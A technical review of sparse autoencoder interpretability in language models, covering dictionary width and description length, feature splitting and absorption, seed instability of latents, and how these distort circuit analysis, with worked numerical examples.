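*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) compares dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to send a model's activations to someone who already has the decoder. Suppose an activation can contain concept A, concept B, both or neither. One dictionary has a latent for each concept. Another has three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly.

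The average number of bits needed to report whether a latent is on, if it is on with probability $p$, is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The two dictionaries then compare as follows, where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both concepts are present:

| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | $p_A + p_B$ | $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ |
| Bits | $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ | $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$ |

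The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0, but whether it needs fewer bits depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each is present 10% of the time and they are independent, they coincide 1% of the time, and the two-latent dictionary needs slightly fewer bits, 0.94 against 0.95. If they instead coincide 8% of the time, the three-latent dictionary needs far fewer, at 0.69. Minimising description length therefore favours a combined latent only when the combination is common, whereas penalising L0 always favours one.

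The same conflict arises with hierarchies. A standard SAE uses one latent for "bird" and another for "other animal", so that only one is ever active. A code that first records whether there is an animal, and then whether it is a bird, always takes fewer bits, but it uses two active latents for every bird. The saving can be tiny. If 10% of activations involve an animal and 2% involve a bird, the hierarchical code takes 0.541 bits and the standard one takes 0.544.

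One way to choose a width is to minimize description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, with equal reconstruction error. The widest learned something close to whole digits, and the narrowest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes that many digits share.

Their argument against extreme width in language models is weaker than it looks. They estimate that a typical GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents needs 1,405 bits per token. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text, they give 13,993 bits, but their own formula, $L_0 \times (7 + \log_2 \text{width})$, gives about 2,006. The typical SAE still has the shorter description, but by a much smaller margin. A researcher using this criterion would also have to decide how much reconstruction error to accept.

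### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot coexist

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the latents must meet at any minimum of the L1-penalized loss. One of these conditions rules out a dictionary that contains both a parent latent and its child.

Let $z$ be the value of a "labrador" latent and $\bar z$ its average over the data. Rescale it as $\tilde z = (z - \bar z)/\bar z$, so that $\tilde z = -1$ whenever the latent is off. Let $\theta$ be the angle between its decoder direction and that of a "dog" latent. At a minimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that $\tilde z$ takes while the "dog" latent is off:

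$$\min_{\text{dog off}} \tilde z \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{\text{dog off}} \tilde z$$

Every labrador is a dog, so when the "dog" latent is off, the "labrador" latent is off too. The only value in the range is −1, which forces $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents would need identical directions. At any other angle, some small change to their values lowers the loss.

A dictionary can avoid this through splitting, where each breed gets its own latent. It can also avoid it through absorption, where it keeps a "labrador" latent and the "dog" latent fires only for breeds without their own latents. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category.

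The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum, and it does not account for the limits of a real encoder. Real SAEs still meet it on familiar data. In a GPT-2 SAE, Dorrell found no violations among all pairs of 3,700 latents on text from the training dataset. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, which are rare in English, fired so widely on French text that another latent never fired without it. A circuit traced on unusual text may therefore contain latents that overlap there but did not overlap on the training data.

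A single dictionary can still contain looser hierarchies. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. They found "feature families", in which a broad latent often fired together with several narrower ones that seldom fired with each other. Their method required only frequent overlap, so a narrow latent could also fire without the broad one. Dorrell's result does not rule out hierarchies of this kind.

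### Does splitting stop?

In Dorrell's analysis, a wide enough dictionary ends up with one latent per activation because, as in the earlier two-number example, a single latent pointing straight at the activation has the lower penalty. Splitting stops earlier only if many activations lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias, or so close to the bias that representing them is not worth the penalty.

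Finer latents are therefore poor evidence of finer features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a case where the underlying features have no coarse and fine levels, yet a random dictionary with 1,000 latents still has a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

Experiments on a small, well-understood task were more encouraging. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports tests on networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple parity problems, so they could have only a limited number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. As the dictionary grew, the number of features found levelled off with a suitable L1 penalty but kept rising with a weak one. This agrees with Dorrell's analysis, in which a stronger penalty leaves more small errors uncorrected. But the researchers knew roughly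 how many features to expect, which nobody knows for a language model.

Concepts that vary continuously have no natural pieces to split into. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. In a large dictionary, this splitting could leave fewer latents for rarer features.

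Their model assumes that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was continuous, 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When their points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs soon stopped dividing them further. Features in real models may well vary in strength in a similar way.

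All this theory concerns the best available dictionary, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on 256 known features packed into 64 dimensions, varying the sparsity penalty, the width and the share of features in parent–child pairs. None of 200 runs recovered all the features. Nor did any of 3,300 runs with a faster training method, although a third of those had only 128 latents, too few to do so. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the median similarity between a feature and its closest latent averaged only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. In one comparison, doubling the width to 512 raised the share of features with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6%. Some of the wider SAEs also had two latents for the same feature, which Plascencia defines as a split.

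These SAEs were far from sparse, with 23% to 48% of their latents active at once on average, compared with well under 1% in the Gemma Scope SAE that has the "short" latent. The experiment shows that good reconstruction guarantees little, but it is weaker evidence of how many latents are wrong in the dictionaries people use for circuit analysis.

### Arbitrary units or different resolutions

If no dictionary width is correct, every circuit depends on a width that someone chose before tracing it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No latent remains for the general category, even though the model may use that category. A circuit for a sentence ending in a full stop would then have a "full stop" node, and a reader could easily conclude that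 the model treats full stops as a special case.

Leask and colleagues accept that the choice of width is subjective and recommend trying several for each task. When they used single latents to detect known concepts, such as the language of a text, the best width varied between datasets.

The more optimistic view is that dictionaries of different widths describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A single "starts with L" feature and a pair of features for "l" and "L" are both accurate, and a researcher who wants one node can group the pair. Splitting would then make a circuit account more complicated but no less faithful.

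The extra length might not appear in the graph of a single prompt, because when split latents are mutually exclusive, only one of them fires at a time. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the width grew from 6,144 to 98,304, so a graph built from the widest SAE would have about as many latent nodes per token as one built from the narrowest. The work increases across prompts, because there are 16 times as many latents to label and a researcher has to trace several sentences before noticing that the "comma" and "full stop" nodes do the same thing.

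The map comparison works for clean splits, where the narrower latents together fire wherever the broad one did and have much the same effects. It fails for other changes that come with a wider dictionary. The "make sure" latent captures information that the smaller SAE lacked. A "blue square" latent merges two units, so a graph that contains it cannot show whether the colour or the shape determined the answer. Absorption stops a general latent from firing on some inputs where it should, which is not a difference of scale. In these cases a circuit account can be wrong or incomplete as well as long.

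Determining whether a particular split reflects the model's own distinctions requires a causal test. Researchers could change each narrower latent inside the model and check whether the effects differ. The different next-word predictions for "the" in mathematics and machine learning suggest that some splits would pass this test. For the splitting reported in GPT-2 Small, however, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* identifies no study showing that the latents have distinct roles.

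## Seed instability: training the same dictionary again

A number called the seed determines a dictionary's random initial weights. If a model has a definite list of features and training finds it, two dictionaries of the same width, trained on the same activations with different seeds, should be nearly the same.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that when they retrained a sparse autoencoder and changed only the random seed, fewer than half of the latents reappeared.

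### Pairing the latents

Latents have no natural order. Shuffling an SAE's encoder rows and decoder columns in the same way produces an SAE that behaves identically. Latent 6510 in one dictionary therefore has no special connection to latent 6510 in another, and researchers have to pair up the latents before comparing them.

They could pair each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, but then several latents might get the same partner. Paulo and Belrose instead gave each latent a partner of its own, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. There are far too many possible pairings to try them all, so they used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one. Suppose each dictionary has three latents, with these similarities:

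| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A1 and A2 are both closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with a similarity of at most 0.3, and the three similarities add up to 1.5. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 raises the total to 1.9.

To find this pairing, the algorithm replaces each similarity with its shortfall from the highest value in its row. It then subtracts the smallest shortfall in each column from the whole column:

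| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the same amount from every entry in a row or column changes the total of every complete pairing equally, so the best pairing stays the best. The algorithm now looks for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column. Here those zeros are A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3. If no such set exists, the algorithm adjusts the rows and columns further until one appears.

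A3 and B3 are paired despite a similarity of only 0.3, because every latent must have a partner. Paulo and Belrose therefore added a cutoff. They ran the matching once on encoder rows and once on decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. They called the others orphans. The cutoff is a convention, but the similarities did form two clusters, one high and one low.

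### How many come back

Paulo and Belrose first trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some latents are much more likely to return than others.

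Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction within the 0.7 cutoff of each of its latents. If $X_i$ is the count for latent $i$, its estimated reappearance probability is

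$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of runs (91 or more) and unstable if it had a match in at most 5% (4 or fewer). About half of the latents were stable and just under a tenth were unstable. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder, which makes it looser. The two studies also differ in the model, the part of it studied and the dictionary size.

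Both groups kept the order of the training data fixed, which probably made their dictionaries more alike than dictionaries trained by two different laboratories would be. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares two SAEs that started from the same weights but received the data in a different order. Under a stricter cutoff of 0.9, only 30% of their latents matched. With different starting weights, about 20% did.

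### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they increased *k* and rose as they trained for longer. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same effect of *k* in Pythia-70M. With three seeds, 64% of latents appeared in all three runs at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. Most latents at *k* = 256 hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the others were stable. The activations had 512 dimensions, so the SAE with *k* = 256 was barely sparse.

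Longer training reduces seed instability only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 92% of latents matched at a width of 512 to 55% at 32,768, although *k* also doubled. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, making dictionaries four times wider reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

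The sparsity rule has a large and more predictable effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same width:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
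| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, but it also reconstructs activations worst.

This probably explains why earlier studies found so much more agreement. Leask and colleagues had found counterparts for 94% of latents. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) also found that ordinary SAEs learned similar directions from different seeds, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Paulo and Belrose point out that these studies used ReLU SAEs, which were also smaller than their own. Size is a poor explanation for Braun and colleagues' result, because their SAE started with 46,080 latents and about 26,000 stayed in use. The matching method also matters little, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results when they let latents share a partner. The L1 penalty is therefore the most likely cause. Delisle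 and Tan (2026) compared ReLU and TopK SAEs directly on GPT-2 in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, and matched 78% of latents between ReLU SAEs and 47% between TopK SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking. They chose the settings that gave each design its highest score, measured as the average similarity across all matched pairs. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, well above ReLU SAEs. The ReLU SAEs also had more latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered their average. Delisle and Tan counted only latents in use, and this difference may explain the disagreement. The 0.80 score still shows that a well-tuned TopK SAE can be much more consistent than the 42% figure suggests.

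Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their latents. Both must reconstruct every activation perfectly from *k* latents, and no two codes with at most *k* active latents may produce the same activation. The data must also include a suitable set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples, where $n$ is the number of latents. With their 16,384 latents, even *k* = 2 would require about 36 quadrillion examples, and they trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error.

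Dictionaries can also agree closely because they share starting weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of them are weak evidence of stability. Archetypal SAEs aim to make dictionaries agree, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their stability to shared starting weights as well.

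### Whether matched latents do the same thing

A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, and two latents with similar decoder directions can still fire on different inputs. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents do so in Pythia-70M. For stable latents, the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. Matched latents therefore seem to respond to much the same text.

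It is less certain that matched latents have the same effect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in vision encoders, which turn images into activations. Li ablated a latent and, separately, its match from another seed, then compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. In the three main settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, but only 59%, 79% and 89% of the pairs above that cutoff passed. If language models are similar, the shares of matched latents overstate how many a researcher could swap between dictionaries without changing the result of an ablation.

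Someone with only one dictionary can estimate which latents would reappear if it were retrained. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single statistic was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be easier for every run to find.

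### What the unmatched latents respond to

Many orphans look like good latents. Paulo and Belrose scored machine-written explanations of the latents by how well the explanations predicted where each latent would fire. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some orphans also scored well. One orphan fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single dictionary can evidently miss patterns that another would represent as a clearly labelled node.

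A good explanation of a latent doesn't show that the model uses the pattern, though. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Explanations of the SAEs' latents could still score highly, but few of the latents were stable.

In the trained GPT-2, unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified a balanced set of 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

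Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of instability, although it might explain unstable latents for word fragments, since one run could absorb "starts with T" into different latents than another. Absorption gets worse with lower *k* and, they say, with longer training, but both changes *increased* the overlap between seeds. Only the effect of width was in the direction that absorption would predict. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they caution that the metric was designed mostly for the residual stream and may not detect it in MLP outputs. This is good evidence that absorption doesn't drive the overall trends, but it doesn't show how many individual orphans result from absorption.

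### Two bases for one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues propose instead that when a latent doesn't reappear in another run, that run may have covered the same part of activation space with different directions.

Imagine that some of a model's activity lies in a plane. One dictionary has three latents in that plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. Another has three pointing at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every latent is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two dictionaries share no latents under the 0.7 rule. Yet either set can express any point in the plane with at most two active latents:

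| Point | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° latent at 1 | 60° and 300° latents at 1 each |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0° and 120° latents at 1 each | 60° latent at 1 |

If we ignore the limits of a real encoder, a TopK loss with *k* = 2 is zero for both dictionaries, so the starting weights can determine which one training finds. An L1 penalty is also the same for both if the points are spread evenly around the plane. But if most points lie at 0°, 120° and 240°, the penalty is lower for the first dictionary, because its latents add up to 1 on those points, while the second dictionary's add up to 2. This would help explain why ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty are more stable.

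Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and 20 more lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, although different runs recovered much the same plane.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied a smaller space than the stable ones. In equal-sized samples, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 500 out of 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also approximated the unstable latents in other runs well. This is only weak evidence that unstable latents appear in the same regions across runs, because two spaces that each fill two-thirds of the available dimensions will overlap heavily by chance. Stronger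 evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one run worked almost as well on another, so they do tend to appear in the same regions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent comes from a choice between equivalent bases.

### Average effects and rare prompts

Unstable latents also seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues set *N* stable latents to zero and, separately, 4*N* unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because these fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Four typical unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent,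 so an unstable latent apparently also does less on average each time it fires.

For reconstructing ordinary text, it is probably true that the latents that don't reappear in a new training run are mostly minor and that other latents cover the same space. This may not hold for circuit analysis, which usually concerns one prompt at a time, because the masking test averaged its results over many tokens and over random groups of latents.

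Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the model's loss by 2 on that token. That is a large effect, but averaged over all tokens it is only 0.00002. The masking test could not rule out latents like this among the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues did not report each latent's effect on only the tokens where it fired, so we can only infer that some exist. Song and colleagues found that rare latents are the least consistent. In their TopK SAEs, matched latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Barez and colleagues also describe rare and context-specific latents as varying the most. A latent for "deceiving the user" might well fire rarely on the ordinary text used to train dictionaries.

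Some latents with large *average* effects also have no match in other training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of TopK SAEs by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

They traced this to a few extremely large activations, which make a single direction account for 97% of the variance in that layer of GPT-2. An SAE can represent this direction with one latent or with several that each point partly along it. Suppose two latents lie 75° to either side of the direction. When both are active, their sideways parts cancel out. Removing one leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which makes the squared error 3.7 times as large as removing both would. Ablation therefore makes each latent look very important, even though another run could use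 a different pair. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty, which discourages such pairs, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%.

This problem affects a small part of the dictionary. The latents that share the dominant direction make up about 1% of those in use, and across all latents, importance and recurrence have a weak positive correlation. After Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with that direction, 78% to 96% of the top 50 matched, depending on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% matched without any correction. The match rate also depends on the ablation method. When they replaced a latent's value with another of its usual nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 matched in GPT-2, but only 28% in Pythia-1.4B. Still, researchers often choose latents for a circuit by their ablation effects, so they could easily pick the ones least likely to recur in another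 training run.

Attribution graphs can have different nodes even when the same subspace recurs across seeds. In the plane example, the point (1, 0) would produce one node with the first dictionary and two with the second, probably with different labels. Measuring how much this changes a whole circuit would require directly comparing graphs from different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from many runs, but even a latent that appears in every run can be wrong. Absorption can lower the loss whatever the starting weights, so every run could plausibly learn a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short".

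## A first-letter circuit that omits the latent doing the work

A "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" causes different errors in different kinds of circuit. An attribution graph for one prompt has a node for the word "short" where a reader would expect a "starts with S" node. A circuit averaged over many prompts has the "starts with S" node, but pruning usually removes the node for "short" because its average effect is too small.

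### One prompt

Suppose a neuron in a later layer helps the model answer "S" by reading the parent direction $p$ ("starts with S") with weight 1. A latent with value $a$ and decoder direction $d$ contributes $a\,(d \cdot p)$ to the neuron's input, and the error node contributes $(x - \hat{x}) \cdot p$.

Suppose for simplicity that the activation is $p$ on "sun" and $p + c$ on "short", where $c$ is a perpendicular direction for the word "short". In a dictionary with full absorption, the parent latent points along $p$. The merged latent points along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and takes the value $\sqrt{2}$ on "short".

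| Source of the neuron's input | "sun" | "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | 1 | 0 |
| Merged latent | 0 | $\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1$ |
| Error node | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the model applies the same rule to both words, so the neuron receives the same input from each, but the two graphs attribute that input to different nodes. If the merged latent is labelled "the word *short*", someone comparing the graphs could wrongly conclude that the model applies a general rule to "sun" and has memorised the first letter of "short" separately.

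Ablating the latents would not correct the mistake. Setting the merged latent to zero on "short" removes the neuron's input, which seems to confirm that the model memorised the letter. The parent latent is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, which seems to confirm that the model doesn't use "starts with S" here. Chanin and colleagues could detect the mistake because they had a probe for the first letter.

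With partial absorption, the graph would exaggerate changes in the parent feature as well as understate its size. In the toy run with varying strengths, a 10% drop in the parent feature cut the parent latent's value by 45%, from 0.22 to 0.12.

Some methods compare two prompts instead of analysing one. Marks and colleagues estimate a latent's effect on an output score $m$ from the change in its value between a "clean" prompt and a "patch" prompt:

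$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

If one prompt has "short" where the other has "dog", the "starts with S" latent is off in both, so its estimated effect is exactly zero. If "short" replaces "sun" instead, the neuron's total input stays at 1, but the contribution from the "starts with S" latent falls by 1 and the merged latent's rises by 1. The method would then report two large, opposite effects for a feature that hadn't changed.

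### Why the error node stays empty

In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption $\delta$, so the error node contributes nothing. On "short", the parent latent contributes $1 - \delta$ to the neuron and the latent for the word contributes $\delta$.

By contrast, a dictionary that lacked the parent direction $p$ and had only a latent along $c$ would reconstruct "short" as $c$, leaving $p$ in the error. The error node would then contribute 1 to the neuron, and a researcher would see that something was unexplained. An error node can therefore reveal that the dictionary is missing a direction, but not that the wrong latent is supplying a direction.

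Real SAEs leave reconstruction errors, so the error nodes in real graphs are not zero. But absorption need not make them much larger, and in a TopK SAE it can make them smaller. When the parent feature in the toy run weakened to 0.75, the merged latent reconstructed it only about 0.02 too strongly.

Pruning doesn't increase the error either, because Marks and colleagues compute it from the full dictionary before discarding any latents. If they then removed the merged latent from the circuit, its contribution would not move to the error node, so a circuit that kept every error node would still lose the neuron's input on "short".

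### Many prompts

To describe a whole task, Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over many examples and keep the nodes whose average is above a threshold. If 10 of 100 words that start with S have been absorbed, each by its own latent, the parent latent contributes 1 on the other 90 words and 0 on those 10, an average of 0.9. Each absorbing latent contributes 1 on a single word, an average of 0.01.

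A threshold of 0.1 keeps only the parent latent. If the researchers set all the other latents to zero, the neuron receives its full input on 90 words and none on the other 10. A score averaged over all 100 words would show that the circuit explains 90% of the input, but a circuit that lost a tenth of the input on every word would get the same score.

Marks and colleagues usually set the discarded nodes to their average values instead of zero. In this example, the ten absorbing latents would then together add a constant 0.1 to the neuron's input on every word. The neuron would receive 1.1 on the ordinary words and 0.1 on the absorbed ones. Its average input would still be 1, as in the full model, so checking only the average would miss the error.

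A threshold just below 0.01 would keep the absorbing latents, along with every other latent with an average effect that small. Chanin and colleagues warn that a circuit may need many more latents than expected for this reason. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents for a typical letter in one wide SAE, which suggests that ten is a modest assumption.

Splitting spreads the contribution more evenly. If a larger dictionary divides the 100 words among several latents, each contributes 1 on its own share and 0 elsewhere:

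| Dictionary | Average contributions | Words covered at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for all words | 1 | 100 |
| Parent latent with 10 words absorbed | 0.9, and ten of 0.01 | 90 |
| Five equal latents | 0.2 each | 100 |
| Twenty equal latents | 0.05 each | 0 |

With twenty latents, the circuit contains no first-letter node, even though the model is unchanged and every word still produces a contribution of 1.

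Something similar happens in a large model. Researchers at Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, as a true "say *during*" latent would be. Each latent they found fired on only some of the prompts, and the latents were less general in larger cross-layer transcoders.

Readable circuits tend to need high thresholds, which make small nodes more likely to disappear. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand, for verbs that follow a relative clause, had 86 nodes at a threshold of 0.1. It explained only 0.21 of the model's performance, on a scale where 1 is the full model. That low figure isn't evidence of absorption, since a high threshold removes many kinds of node.

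Marks and colleagues' scoring would also miss some word-specific latents. They scored their circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because early layers typically handle specific tokens, and the tokens in test examples need not match those used to find the circuit. This is reasonable for testing grammar, but it can't show whether the circuit lacks word-specific latents in the first layers.

### Words beginning with E

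In 2025, researchers looked for omissions like these in Gemma 2 2B. They used 5,000 prompts in Chanin and colleagues' format, each asking for the first letter of a word beginning with E, and applied a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents to layer 5.

To estimate how much each latent favoured "E" over the other letters, they multiplied the latent's value by the gradient of Chanin and colleagues' score difference with respect to that value. Averaged over all the prompts, the estimates for latents 16070 and 13484 were about ten times higher than those for any other latent. A sparse circuit for the task would presumably keep those two and hold the rest at their average values.

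On about 20% of the prompts, however, the latent with the highest estimate was neither of the two. The researchers counted these prompts, including one for the first letter of "Env", as failures of the circuit.

The 20% figure is the share of prompts on which the circuit would lack the most important latent, not the share on which it would give the wrong answer. On those prompts, one of the main latents could have been a close second and enough to produce an "E". The estimates also rely on gradients, which only approximate the effect of removing a latent. If they are roughly right, though, the average hides which latent matters most on one prompt in five.

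For each failure, the researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the decoder direction of the top latent and those of the two main latents, and took the higher value. It exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of failures. Among all the latents in the dictionary, nearly a quarter exceeded 0.025 with at least one of the two, which is about what you would expect from random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space.

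They concluded that SAE computation is diffuse and follows no clear geometric pattern. But the latents that take over do show a pattern. They are less similar to the main ones than latents picked at random, since 6% of the top latents pass a cutoff that nearly a quarter of all latents pass. This may partly be a selection effect. A latent that resembles a main latent will tend to fire alongside it, so the latents that stand out when the main ones are weak will tend to point in other directions.

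### Whether absorption explains the failures

The similarity test seems to rule out absorption, which is otherwise a likely explanation, because an absorbing latent should contain some of the "starts with E" direction. The test's cutoff of 0.025 comes from the absorption metric, but that metric compares a latent with a probe, and this experiment compared latents with each other.

The two comparisons can give different answers because the main latents may be only loosely aligned with the probe. In the "short" example, the main latent had a similarity of about 0.6 with the S probe, and the absorbing latent had 0.12. Let $w$ be the probe direction and $u$ a direction perpendicular to it. Two latents with those similarities could be

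$$d_{\text{main}} = 0.6\,w + 0.8\,u, \qquad d_{\text{absorbing}} = 0.12\,w - 0.09\,u + r$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to both $w$ and $u$. The similarity between the latents is $0.6 \times 0.12 - 0.8 \times 0.09 = 0$. The absorbing latent easily passes the metric's cutoff and yet is perpendicular to the main latent.

This example also weakens the researchers' conclusion that SAE circuits may contain entirely different, orthogonal pathways. Both latents above would feed a later neuron that reads $w$, so two latents can have orthogonal directions and still play the same role in the same pathway.

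The perfect cancellation in the example is a special case, though. If the two directions had nothing in common apart from $w$, their similarity would be about 0.07, with chance variation of about 0.02, so nearly all such pairs would exceed 0.025. If the latents for E resemble those for S, then absorption would normally leave more similarity than the experiment found. That counts against the simplest account, in which an absorbing latent is a word's own direction with a piece of the main latent's direction added. It doesn't rule out absorption, because the main latents for E may be less well aligned with the probe, and the rest of the two directions may not be independent, as the low figure of 6% suggests.

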